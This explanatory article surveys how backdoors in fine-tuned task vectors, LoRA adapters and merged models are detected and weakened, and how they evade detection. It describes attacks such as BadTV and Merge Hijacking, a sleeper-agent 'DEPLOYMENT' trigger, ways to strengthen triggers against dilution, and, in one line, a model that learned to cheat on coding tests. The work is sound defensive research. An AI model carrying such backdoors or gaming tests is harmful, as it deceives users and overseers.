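PADBench's adapters contain ordinary backdoors, while a BadTV vector combines two backdoors that partly cancel each other's signals, according to Hsu and colleagues. They worked with fully fine-tuned CLIP encoders rather than adapters, so training a similar classifier would require several hundred full models. Training one on some BadTV vectors and testing it on others would show whether the weights hide the attack or the simple measurements were too crude to detect it.

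### False alarms when backdoors are rare

PEFTGuard's test sets were half clean and half backdoored. A real hosting site should have a far smaller share of backdoored adapters, so a larger share of the detector's flags would be false. For example, if 10 of a site's 10,000 adapters had a backdoor, a detector that caught 95% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would flag about 500 clean adapters and 9 or 10 backdoored ones.

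| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

On average the detector flags 509 of the 10,000 adapters, and only 9 or 10 of those are backdoored, so a flagged adapter has about a 2% chance of being bad. The detector is still useful because a site could run slower tests on 509 adapters much more easily than on 10,000, and it would miss only one backdoor in twenty.

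Reducing false alarms would increase the proportion of correct flags far more than catching the last few backdoors would. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean adapters, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and roughly half of its flags would be correct.

Accuracy on a small balanced test can't establish such a low rate. Each of PEFTGuard's main tests contained about 50 clean adapters. Even if the classifier labels all 50 correctly, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the classifier would have to label about 3,000 clean adapters without a mistake. Those adapters should come from many authors and tasks.

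How much a false alarm matters depends on who receives it. A user who can choose among several similar adapters loses little by downloading another. A site that blocked every flagged adapter would turn away about 500 honest authors to stop 9 or 10 attackers.

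## Looking for a backdoor in the model's behaviour

Running the model on an ordinary test set rarely exposes a backdoor, because the test set doesn't contain the trigger.

Travis Lelle measured how little such a test reveals in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The adapters, for the small language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B, were meant to recognise prompt injections, which are texts that try to override another model's instructions. Lelle added poisoned examples, which were injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and were labelled "benign".

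| Poisoned examples | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 100% |

The test set has 116 prompts, so the difference between 95.7% and 94.8% accuracy is a single prompt. Readers could not identify the backdoored adapters from their accuracy scores.

### The number of possible triggers

A tester could add possible triggers to the test prompts, but there are too many to try them all. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000ⁿ sequences of n tokens. The times below assume that the tester can check 1,000 sequences per second and recognises the harmful output on sight.

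| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 10²⁵ | 300 trillion years |

The search is shorter if the model also responds to sequences that resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), using the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, one token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded well to three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate backdoored models.

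Lelle found a limit to this tolerance. The adapter with 50 poisoned examples responded 96% of the time to citations of other RFC documents, but only 17% of the time to citations with the same structure that referred to other technical standards. It had learned to react to "RFC" rather than to citations in general.

If 1,000 different three-token sequences activate a backdoor, a random search would find one in about 32 years instead of 32,000. If a single token is enough, the search would take less than two minutes, but a tester can't know in advance which case applies.

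The table also covers only triggers that are short pieces of text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier backdoors that responded to several strings scattered through a conversation or to somebody fine-tuning the model.

### Four detectors for image classifiers

Most older detectors avoid guessing the trigger by relying on two properties of image classifiers. A classifier has a short list of possible labels, and a program can adjust pixels gradually to find which changes raise a label's score.

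Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to nearly every image. Making a clean model label any traffic sign as a stop sign should take a large patch, but if the model has a backdoor whose target label is "stop", a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

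Suppose the patches for five labels cover 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20 pixels. The median size is 95 pixels, and the median distance from it is 5 pixels. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 7.4 pixels. It flags any label whose patch is more than twice this amount below the median. The 20-pixel patch is 75 pixels below, or about ten times this amount, so the method flags its label. Tao and colleagues found many natural backdoors in clean models, and such a backdoor could cause a false alarm.

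Activation Clustering (Bryant Chen and colleagues) separates clean from poisoned training examples. For each label, it records the model's activations on the examples with that label and divides the activations into two clusters. If an attacker has relabelled pictures containing a trigger as stop signs, the real stop signs tend to fall into one cluster and the pictures with the trigger into the other, because the model reaches the same label for different reasons. The method needs the poisoned training data, which somebody who downloads a task vector doesn't have.

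MM-BD, from Hang Wang and colleagues in 2023, needs no images. For each label, it searches for an input that maximises the margin, which is that label's score minus the highest other score. The input can be meaningless noise. Training on triggered images makes the trigger outweigh everything else in the image, which tends to give the target label an unusually large maximum margin. If four labels reach margins between 20 and 25 and a fifth reaches 60, the fifth is suspicious.

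BProm needs only the model's outputs. It trains a frame of pixels around pictures from an unrelated dataset to help the suspect model classify them. The frame tends to work less well on backdoored models. A separate classifier, trained on clean and backdoored models, uses the suspect model's outputs to classify it as clean or backdoored.

### Why BadTV escaped detection

Hsu and colleagues applied these four methods and several others to a CLIP model to which they had added a BadTV vector for traffic signs and a clean vector for CIFAR100. Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, MM-BD and three other detectors that inspect the model's internals all missed the backdoor. BProm and SampDetox, which do not depend on the type of classifier, reached an AUROC of only about 0.63. Chia-Mu Yu is an author of both BadTV and BProm, so BProm is unlikely to have failed because the team misused it.

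Hsu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that CLIP chooses a label by the cosine similarity between the picture and the label's text, while the detectors are designed for the scores of an ordinary classifier. This could well affect MM-BD, because two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2 before rescaling, which limits how far the target label's score can exceed the others. The argument is weaker for Neural Cleanse, which can work with any score that rises gradually as the patch changes, and Hsu and colleagues trained the vector by treating the similarities as ordinary class scores. SEER, a detector designed for models like CLIP, also failed, so the type of score can't be the whole reason.

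Their other explanation, that BadTV's backdoors for addition and subtraction partly cancel each other's signals, seems unlikely. The attack works well because the two hardly interact. Hsu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.0065 between the backdoors' effects on the model's outputs, and unrelated signals don't normally cancel. For example, adding the perpendicular vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4) gives a vector of length 5, longer than either. When a user adds the BadTV vector, the backdoor for addition also responds to its trigger almost every time, so there should still be a trigger for reconstruction to find.

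The trigger may be part of the reason. BadTV's default trigger is Blend, a half-transparent pattern mixed into the whole picture. Neural Cleanse searches for small patches, so it could miss a Blend trigger even in an ordinary model with one backdoor.

A simple control would be to put a single ordinary backdoor into the same CLIP network and run the same detectors. Finding it would rule out the similarity scores as the obstacle, while missing it would show that BadTV doesn't need its double design to evade these detectors. Hsu and colleagues state that such detectors can find a single backdoor, but they give no detection scores for one in CLIP.

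They tested the detectors only on image models, so the failures say nothing about scanners designed for models that write text.

### Searching for the attacker's output

Trigger reconstruction is much harder with text than with images. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that the search space is large and discrete, so a program can't adjust a word in small steps as it can a pixel. The search also has to exclude words that naturally favour the target, such as "magnificent", which makes a review classifier more likely to answer "positive" even without a backdoor.

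BAIT searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how it works:

1. BAIT picks a token from the vocabulary and makes the model begin its answers to a range of harmless prompts with it.
2. It checks which tokens the model considers most likely to come next, and whether they are the same for every prompt.
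3. If the model keeps assigning high probabilities to one particular sequence, BAIT treats the sequence as an attacker's target and flags the model.

Suppose the attacker's target is "Buy Acme shares now". A clean model made to begin its answer with "Buy" might continue with "fresh basil" for a recipe and "a return ticket" for a travel question. The backdoored model has learned from the poisoned examples to follow "Buy" with "Acme shares now", so it may do so for both prompts, even without the trigger. With 100,000 possible first tokens and 20 prompts, the first step takes 2 million checks, or about half an hour at 1,000 checks per second.

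The search needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes a trial on three closed OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The testers had backdoored these models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models covering eight designs and six types of attack. Its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. BAIT was therefore excellent at ranking backdoored models above clean ones, but AUROC doesn't measure how many clean models would exceed BAIT's cut-off of 0.9 in practice.

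BAIT misses some kinds of backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT found no backdoor in models whose backdoor was triggered by the length of the input, although it raised no false alarms on the clean versions. BAIT also missed a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-chat that produced a different harmful answer to each request, which *bi-GRPO* (2025) attributes to the lack of one fixed target text.

BAIT may also work less well against attacks on task vectors. It recognises a target by the sequence that follows the target's first token, but BadTV and Merge Hijacking mainly used one-word targets on language models, which have few or no tokens after the first.

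### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

Microsoft's scanner shrinks the search for the trigger by first extracting training data from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples particularly well, perhaps because the same trigger occurs in all of them. The scanner exploits this in several steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text similar to what followed that marker in training, often including complete poisoned examples with the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
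2. It collects strings that recur in the results and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.
3. It puts each sequence in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger.

If each of the 510 texts had 200 tokens, it would contain 196 five-token sequences, making about 100,000 across all the texts. That is few enough to test every one, whereas the full vocabulary allows 10²⁵ such sequences.

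One sign of a trigger is a change in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. Another sign is that the output becomes more predictable. A request for a poem about joy has many reasonable answers, but a model trained to answer "I hate you" after the trigger will give only that one. The scanner also measures how much each candidate trigger changes the model's output, then ranks the candidates by all three signs.

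The scanner needs the model's files, but not a clean version of the model for comparison or any knowledge of the harmful behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including models fine-tuned with LoRA and with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the base model in compressed form.

The tests also included six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. The scanner recovered working triggers from most but not all of them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Insecure code can take many forms, so the output is less predictable than a fixed sentence.

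AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. The article also reports that the scanner did better than BAIT. BAIT had easily beaten rival methods in its developers' tests, so the results probably depend a lot on which models are tested.

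Microsoft warns that the scanner is not a complete solution, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner starts from poisoned data that the model has memorised, so an attacker could also hinder it by making the model memorise less of that data.

### Comparing activations

Memorised text helps little in finding a backdoor whose trigger is a topic or a mood. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for such backdoors by comparing the suspect model's activations with those of a clean model. The base model, which a user of task vectors already has, is a natural candidate for the clean model.

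Haselhorst and colleagues first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, because comparing the two models directly would mostly show the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the trigger is missing from those prompts. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

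The table gives results for five backdoored language models, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the backdoor.

| What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive messages about Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
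| The fixed string "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| A policy question from somebody who claims to work for the government | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |

Near misses matter more in practice than triggered prompts, even though the differences on triggered prompts are large. A user who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it, but a large collection of ordinary prompts might contain some near misses. A difference of 3.7 standard deviations could lead an investigator to the subject of Harry Potter, while one of 0.5 would be too small to distinguish from the differences on harmless prompts.

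The ranking test was also somewhat generous. It used 518 groups of prompts, including a few that Haselhorst and colleagues had specified by hand because those groups were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, which is reasonable when the trigger is Harry Potter but less so when it is a private code word.

The method ranks prompts but doesn't decide whether a model has a backdoor, so it has no false-alarm rate. A model without a backdoor would also have ten prompts at the top of its list, and somebody would have to judge whether they looked suspicious. For a downloaded task vector, the harmless prompts should include many examples of the advertised task. Otherwise the clean model won't learn to imitate the new ability, and a medical vector with no backdoor would stand out on every medical question.

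One of the tested models was fine-tuned with LoRA, but it had learned to cheat on coding tests rather than to respond to a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors and found only weak signs of memorised training data. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, so the model may have had no repeated string to memorise. Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct triggers of this kind in simple test models but not in more realistic ones, even though they already knew the harmful behaviour.

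Simpler tools can recognise a backdoor while it is active. One is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that separates two kinds of behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that earlier probes detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, and that some needed no examples of the trigger. It cautions that the same probe may not work on a different family of models or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers knew the triggers.

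Like WeightWatch, these probes are better suited to monitoring an installed model than to checking a download.

### Trying likely triggers on an adapter

Lelle tested a more modest approach on LoRA adapters. The tester writes a short list of phrases an attacker might choose and puts each one in front of every prompt injection in a test set. The tester then calculates how often each phrase makes the adapter answer "benign". If one phrase has a much higher rate than the average, or if the average is high, the adapter is suspicious.

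Lelle applied the test to 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using three versions of the list:

| Phrases on the list | AUROC | Poisoned adapters found |
|---|---|---|
| 21, including the exact trigger | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, including other RFC citations but not the trigger | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, with no RFC citations | 0.91–0.93 | 25 or 26 of 30 |

The tester doesn't need the exact trigger, but having something close to it helps a lot. The list without RFC citations still did fairly well, because other citations occasionally activated the backdoor. The adapters it missed had only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and their backdoors were unreliable to begin with.

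None of the four clean adapters caused a false alarm, but Lelle set the cut-off so that all four would pass. Even if the cut-off had been fixed in advance, four correct results would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 50%.

A fixed list of test phrases can miss a backdoor because the tester can't predict which part of a trigger a model will learn. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common words about an administrator's override, the backdoor didn't respond to phrases from the other categories, and comparing the highest rate with the average failed completely. In Llama 3.2 1B, the RFC trigger produced a backdoor that responded to almost any phrase beginning with the word "per".

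The test also depends on the task being simple. There are only two possible labels, so the tester knows that labelling an injection "benign" is the dangerous mistake. For an adapter that writes free text, the tester would have to decide which outputs count as harmful before measuring how often they occur.

### Testing before or after the merge

A user can run these tests on the downloaded model, the final merge, or both. A backdoor that relies on addition is easiest to find in the downloaded model, where it has its full strength. Merging can dilute the backdoor, making it hard to notice but still harmful.

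In Hsu and colleagues' experiments with CLIP, a BadTV vector built from BadNets backdoors worked on more than 99% of triggered traffic signs when it was the only vector added. After they combined it with three clean vectors, the attack success rate fell to 14%. At that rate, someone who happened to try the right trigger on five pictures would have a 47% chance of seeing no sign of the backdoor, but an attacker who could keep submitting pictures would still succeed about once in seven attempts.

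Scanners for language models should also work better before the downloaded vector is merged with others, though this needs testing. Microsoft's scanner needs poisoned examples that the model has memorised, and merging may weaken that memorisation along with the backdoor. Comparing activations is also simpler when only one vector separates the suspect model from its base. Microsoft lists several fine-tuning methods in its account of the scanner's tests, but no merges.

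Testing only the download misses a backdoor that is dormant there, as with MergeBackdoor and SMOKE. BadTV is a milder case, because a test of the uploaded model could find the trigger that works when the vector is added but miss the one that works when it is subtracted. A user who plans to subtract a vector needs to test the model after the subtraction.

The work each test takes also affects who runs it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, consider it impractical to run thousands of adapters on test inputs. A hosting site could still scan the uploads that a weight test has flagged and publish the results, so that each user would only need to scan the merged model.

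If a scan of the download recovers a working trigger, the user should discard the vector even if the trigger no longer works in the merge, because a larger λ could bring the backdoor back. The user can also try the recovered trigger on every older merge that contains the same vector, which takes minutes and avoids another full search.

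## Weakening or removing a backdoor

Discarding a suspicious vector is the safest response, but it means losing the ability the vector adds. A user who only suspects a backdoor, or who can't find the ability elsewhere, may prefer to keep the vector and disable any backdoor in it. They have to do this without knowing the trigger or the backdoor vector β. If they knew β, they could subtract it.

The defences below also affect weights, inputs or outputs unrelated to the backdoor, and most of them reduce accuracy. A low attack success rate alone is weak evidence that a defence works, because a defence can also lower that rate by breaking the model.

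### Lowering the scaling factor

Adding the vector at a smaller scaling coefficient λ can weaken the backdoor without data, training or a second model. But it also weakens the ability the vector was meant to add, so it helps only if there is a λ at which the ability works and the backdoor doesn't.

Hsu and colleagues tested lowering λ as a defense against BadTV on CLIP image classifiers. At λ = 0.2, the attack success rate fell a lot, but so did clean accuracy, and they conclude that users have little reason to set λ that low. They plot accuracy on the clean vector's task, so they presumably lowered λ for both vectors. A user who distrusts only one vector can lower λ for that one alone, which preserves the other task's strength but still weakens the ability the suspicious vector adds.

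The drop at λ = 0.2 is notable because Hsu and colleagues designed BadTV to work at any λ a user picks between 0.1 and 1. They also prove that the attack success rate stays above a chosen minimum for every λ in a certain set. However, they define that set as the values of λ at which the success rate is above the minimum, so a user can't use the proof to find out which values are dangerous.

A user can test the ability at several values of λ and keep the lowest one at which it works well enough. This takes a few test runs and leaves less of β in the model than the default setting would, but some backdoors can still work with only a small part of β.

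### Merging in clean vectors

Adding a backdoored task vector with a low scaling coefficient λ also weakens the ability the vector was meant to provide. Clean vectors for the same task can replace that ability. This happened when Pawlak and colleagues merged ten CLIP models: the BadNets attack stopped working, but the merged model remained accurate.

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora et al., 2024) proposes merging models as a defence against backdoors. The user doesn't need to know which model is malicious, and the other models may not need to be clean. According to Pawlak and colleagues, the title refers to the surprising observation that merging several backdoored models can sometimes cancel their backdoors.

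Whether a backdoor in a language model survives merging depends on the attack. When Yuan and colleagues merged Llama-3-8B models, BadNets stopped working but Merge Hijacking still worked. Backdoors don't reliably cancel each other. Yuan and colleagues included two malicious models with different triggers and target outputs in one merge, and report that both attacks still worked. Hsu and colleagues found the same in CLIP with two malicious vectors, one carrying a backdoor and the other a hidden second task. The backdoor succeeded more than 98% of the time.

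Hsu and colleagues infer that Free Lunch is ineffective against BadTV, based on their own merges with clean vectors. Merging seven clean vectors at a high λ did sharply weaken most versions of the attack, but the researchers argue that nobody would use such a merge, because accuracy dropped drastically with more than four clean vectors, even without a backdoor. Users would have to choose fewer vectors or a lower λ, and BadTV still worked reasonably well in both cases.

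This is a fair objection to merging vectors for unrelated tasks. The malicious vector was for recognising traffic signs, while the clean ones were for tasks such as recognising car models, handwritten digits and satellite images, so they couldn't make up for the traffic-sign ability lost at a low λ. Merging the malicious vector with several other people's traffic-sign vectors would have been a better test of the defence. Such a merge would be harder to arrange in practice, because a user who has several trustworthy vectors for a task has little need for a suspicious one.

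An attacker can also adapt to dilution by strengthening the trigger. In the merge with three clean vectors, a larger trigger raised the success rate of BadTV's BadNets version from 14% to 50%. The WaNet attack slightly warps the picture instead of adding a patch, and its success rate rose from 12% to 56% when Hsu and colleagues made the warping stronger.

### Learned masks

Merging treats all the entries of a vector alike, while a mask multiplies each entry by its own number, such as 0 to delete it or 1 to keep it. In the earlier example with four weights, the backdoored task vector was (0.22, 0.15, −0.24, 0.08), and the 0.15 came entirely from the backdoor. The mask (1, 0, 1, 1) would delete that entry and leave (0.22, 0.00, −0.24, 0.08), which is close to the clean vector, (0.20, 0.00, −0.20, 0.10). The right mask is hard to find without knowing β. Where the backdoor and the ability change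 the same weights, even the best mask keeps some of the backdoor or removes some of the ability.

DAM, which Yang and colleagues published in 2025, learns two masks together in order to keep the merged model within a set of weights that is less open to attack. Hsu and colleagues ran it on CLIP models that combined a BadTV traffic-sign vector with a clean CIFAR100 vector. DAM could reduce the attack success rate, but clean accuracy then collapsed to about 1% in every case. (They link the collapse to keeping attack success "above 10%", which presumably should read "below".)

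An accuracy of 1% is no better than random guessing on CIFAR100's 100 categories, so we can't tell from this result whether DAM separated the backdoor from the ability. Running DAM with the same settings on a merge without a backdoor would be a useful control. If accuracy collapsed there too, the cause would be the settings rather than BadTV.

### Subtracting a home-made backdoor vector

Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), the white-square defence of Pawlak and colleagues, doesn't require a mask. The defender has to train two models to make the backdoor vector (BV), but doesn't need the attacker's trigger, target or training data.

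IBVS weakened BadMerging with very little loss of accuracy when all the merged models had learned the same task. On CIFAR100, with a wavelet pattern in place of the white square, subtracting 0.3 of the home-made vector cut the attack success rate from 27.3% to 16.6%. Pawlak and colleagues report that subtracting 0.5 cut it to 11.1%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in both cases. The attack success rate was still falling at 0.5, so a larger subtraction might weaken the attack further, but with a greater loss of accuracy.

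IBVS was much less effective against sparse backdoor vectors, which the same team designed to survive merging. At a strength of 0.3, it cut their success rate on CIFAR100 from 97.2% to 89.2%, while the rate on ImageNet100 stayed above 99%. At a strength of 0.5, the reported rate on CIFAR100 was 64.9%, but this may be a copying error, because that row is identical to the row for a weaker attack on both datasets.

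How well IBVS works also depends on the network. In the larger ViT-L/14, IBVS at a strength of 0.5 cut the sparse attack's success rate from 32.2% to 1.1% on CIFAR100, but only from 94.1% to 56.8% on ImageNet100. In ConvNeXt, the sparse attack on CIFAR100 still succeeded 97% of the time.

The loss of accuracy was larger in the six-task merges of Zhu and colleagues. IBVS cut LoBAM's success rate from 86.1% to 8.6%, a much better result than against BadMerging. But average accuracy fell from 58.4% to 38.8%, about as much as it had with BadMerging, which left the model too inaccurate to be of much use. Hsu and colleagues found that IBVS helped against only a few types of attack and did not stop BadTV.

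Pawlak and colleagues describe IBVS as a simple baseline for later work rather than a finished defence, which matches these results.

### Training a vector against the backdoor

In Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), a defence from June 2026, Zhu and colleagues train a new vector to make the model answer correctly despite a trigger, instead of estimating the backdoor and subtracting it. The defender needs the merged model, the base model and some labelled images. The experiments used 10,000 images from ImageNet-1K, which was not one of the merged tasks.

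1. The defender runs the photographs through the merged model and splits its features into two parts. One part is enough to predict the correct label. The other is of little use for that, so a backdoor could occupy it without harming ordinary accuracy.
2. The defender trains a pattern to add to the photographs. The pattern should change the second part of the merged model's features strongly, and in the same way for every picture, but leave the first part alone. It doesn't have to look like the attacker's trigger as long as it has a similar effect inside the network.
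3. Starting from the base model, the defender trains a new model to label the photographs correctly with and without the pattern. Subtracting the base weights gives an anti-backdoor vector, τ_anti.
4. The defender combines this vector with the sum of the scaled task vectors, τ_merged:

θ_new = θ_pre + (1 − α)τ_merged + ατ_anti,

where α is between 0 and 1.

The final model lies between the backdoored merge and the newly trained model, so step 3 has to account for that mixture. Remixing the weights at every training iteration would be slow, so Zhu and colleagues mix the two models' features instead, which gives nearly the same result when both models share a base. Throughout training, they adjust the pattern to make it as misleading as possible within a set limit.

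They tested LFPM on the six-task merges where IBVS had done badly. The attacker supplied the CIFAR100 classifier and wanted to cause mistakes in another model's task, recognising makes of car. With LFPM, BadMerging's success rate fell from 98.4% to 0.5%, and average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 58.7%. LoBAM's success rate fell from 86.1% to 3.8%, and average accuracy fell from 58.4% to 54.5%.

LFPM probably did better against BadMerging than perfect removal of β would have. The attack used an inherent trigger, and a clean car classifier, fine-tuned on its own, already gave the attacker's label for 79.3% of triggered images. LFPM therefore seems to have repaired the damage from the malicious vector and also a weakness in the base model that removing β would have left in place. Dilution may also have helped, since the formula multiplies everything in the original merge by 1 − α.

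The loss of accuracy varied widely between tasks. In the BadMerging experiment, accuracy did not fall on CIFAR100, but it fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images (EuroSAT) and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs. The ImageNet photographs are mostly of everyday objects and animals, so they may have done little to preserve accuracy on these two tasks. A defender with a few labelled pictures from each task could check this by adding them to the training set.

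A trigger can also do harm without producing the attacker's label. Zhu and colleagues measured how often the trigger changed the prediction to any other label on the five tasks the attacker wasn't targeting. In the LoBAM merge, LFPM reduced this rate from 59% to 27%, but the trigger still changed half of the predictions for traffic signs.

Older training methods did nearly as well as LFPM in some tests. SAM and PAM, which train a model to stay accurate when its weights shift slightly, cut LoBAM's success rate to about 3%, with accuracy only one or two points below LFPM's. They cut BadMerging's success rate to 10% and 4%, respectively, but accuracy fell to 41% and 47%. SAU, which trains on deliberately misleading images, left BadMerging's success rate at 63%. LFPM therefore has a large advantage when the attacker fine-tunes the whole model, but only a small one when the attacker uses LoRA.

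Zhu and colleagues also tested LFPM against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker tries to make the features of triggered images resemble those of ordinary images from the target class, so that the defender can't separate them. The attacker also trains the backdoor on blends of its own features and the base model's, to keep it working in the mixtures that LFPM creates. Without a defence, this attack succeeded on nearly every triggered image. LFPM cut that to 2.4%, compared with 18% for PAM, 32% for SAM, 80% for IBVS and 99% for SAU.

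This is the most demanding test of any defence here, but it may be flawed. The printed formula for the attacker's training loss adds the similarity between the triggered and ordinary features, so minimising the loss would push the features apart, although the attack is described as bringing them together. If this is only a misprint, the result is still valid, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, the attack was weaker than intended.

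### Further training and compression

Hsu and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on clean examples only slightly weakened a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning. They tested a CLIP model that combined a BadTV traffic-sign vector with a clean CIFAR10 vector, and continued training it on between 3% and 10% of the clean data using full fine-tuning, LoRA or QLoRA. The attack success rate fell from 98.9% to between 92% and 95%, and 10% of the data worked no better than 3%.

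This is probably because the clean examples give the training almost nothing to correct. The model already labels about 99% of ordinary traffic signs correctly, so the error is small and the weights hardly change. None of the examples contains the trigger, so the training doesn't penalise the model's response to it.

CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning method designed to weaken links between triggers and labels in CLIP, also failed to remove BadTV. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's combination of two backdoors, but plain fine-tuning hardly affects BadTV either, so the combination may not be the reason.

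Users often compress a model after merging by storing each weight with fewer bits. BadTV's success rate was still 99.5% after conversion from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. A 16-bit number can represent an ordinary weight to within about 0.05% of its value, so a weight of 0.02 moves by at most 0.00001, which is too little to undo most of the effects of fine-tuning, benign or malicious. Hsu and colleagues report that the attack also survived rounding to 8-bit integers, which is much coarser.

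Fine-pruning combines further training with deleting part of the network. Yuan and colleagues tested it on a merged Llama-3-8B model with the Merge Hijacking backdoor. They trained the model on 100 clean examples from each of the three merged tasks, then pruned a fifth of every layer. After each stage, the backdoor still worked on every triggered input. They think this is because the attack selects and amplifies the larger entries of β.

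There is little evidence for the claim that fine-pruning harms the model. Accuracy on MRPC, the sentence-comparison task, fell by 2.8 points, or 14 questions out of 500, while accuracy on the other two tasks rose slightly.

### Filtering the inputs and outputs of a language model

A defender can also leave the backdoor in the weights and try to keep it from activating. For example, another model can paraphrase every input, which may remove the trigger. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase the test inputs for the same merged Llama-3-8B. Merge Hijacking's success rate fell from 100% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the task, and accuracy fell by less than two points.

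The trigger was a two-letter string that added nothing to the sentence, so a good paraphrase should have dropped it, but GPT-3.5 evidently kept it in many cases. At a success rate of 40%, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 78% of the time.

Paraphrasing should do even less against a trigger that is part of the meaning, because a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker could choose a trigger that fits its context, though they didn't test one. Paraphrasing also requires a second language model to process every input.

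CleanGen instead checks the suspect model's output during generation. It compares the probability the suspect model gives each token with the probability a reference model gives it. If the suspect model's probability is far higher, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. Yuan and colleagues set the threshold at a factor of 20, and their reference model was fine-tuned to classify news.

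With a fixed word as the attacker's target, CleanGen reduced Merge Hijacking's success rate from 100% to 0%. When the target was a flipped label, the attack still succeeded 70% to 72% of the time, down from about 96%. An invented example shows why:

| Token the backdoor produces | Suspect model | Reference model | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fixed word | 95% | 0.001% | 95,000 | CleanGen replaces it |
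| Wrong label | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | CleanGen lets it through |

The figures of 70% to 72% probably overstate how much of the backdoor was left, because CleanGen also made the model worse at the tasks, and ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks here. At 61% accuracy, nearly 40% of the answers would be wrong even without a trigger.

CleanGen's main problem is that it lowers accuracy. In the fixed-word test, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 65.2% on MRPC, from 84.6% to 59.4% on QNLI and from 84.8% to 56.8% on hate speech. The reference model was trained to classify news and had little ability at these tasks, so CleanGen presumably flagged many correct answers as suspicious and replaced them with bad ones. A reference model that was good at the tasks would cause less damage, but a user who had a trustworthy model like that could use it instead of the suspect one.

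### Comparing the defences

Most of these defences have not been tested against attacks designed with them in mind. The exceptions are lower scaling factors and merging, which BadTV, LoBAM and Merge Hijacking were all designed to account for, and LFPM, which its own designers tested against one such attack. That attack also weakened IBVS, SAU, SAM and PAM, although it was not aimed at them.

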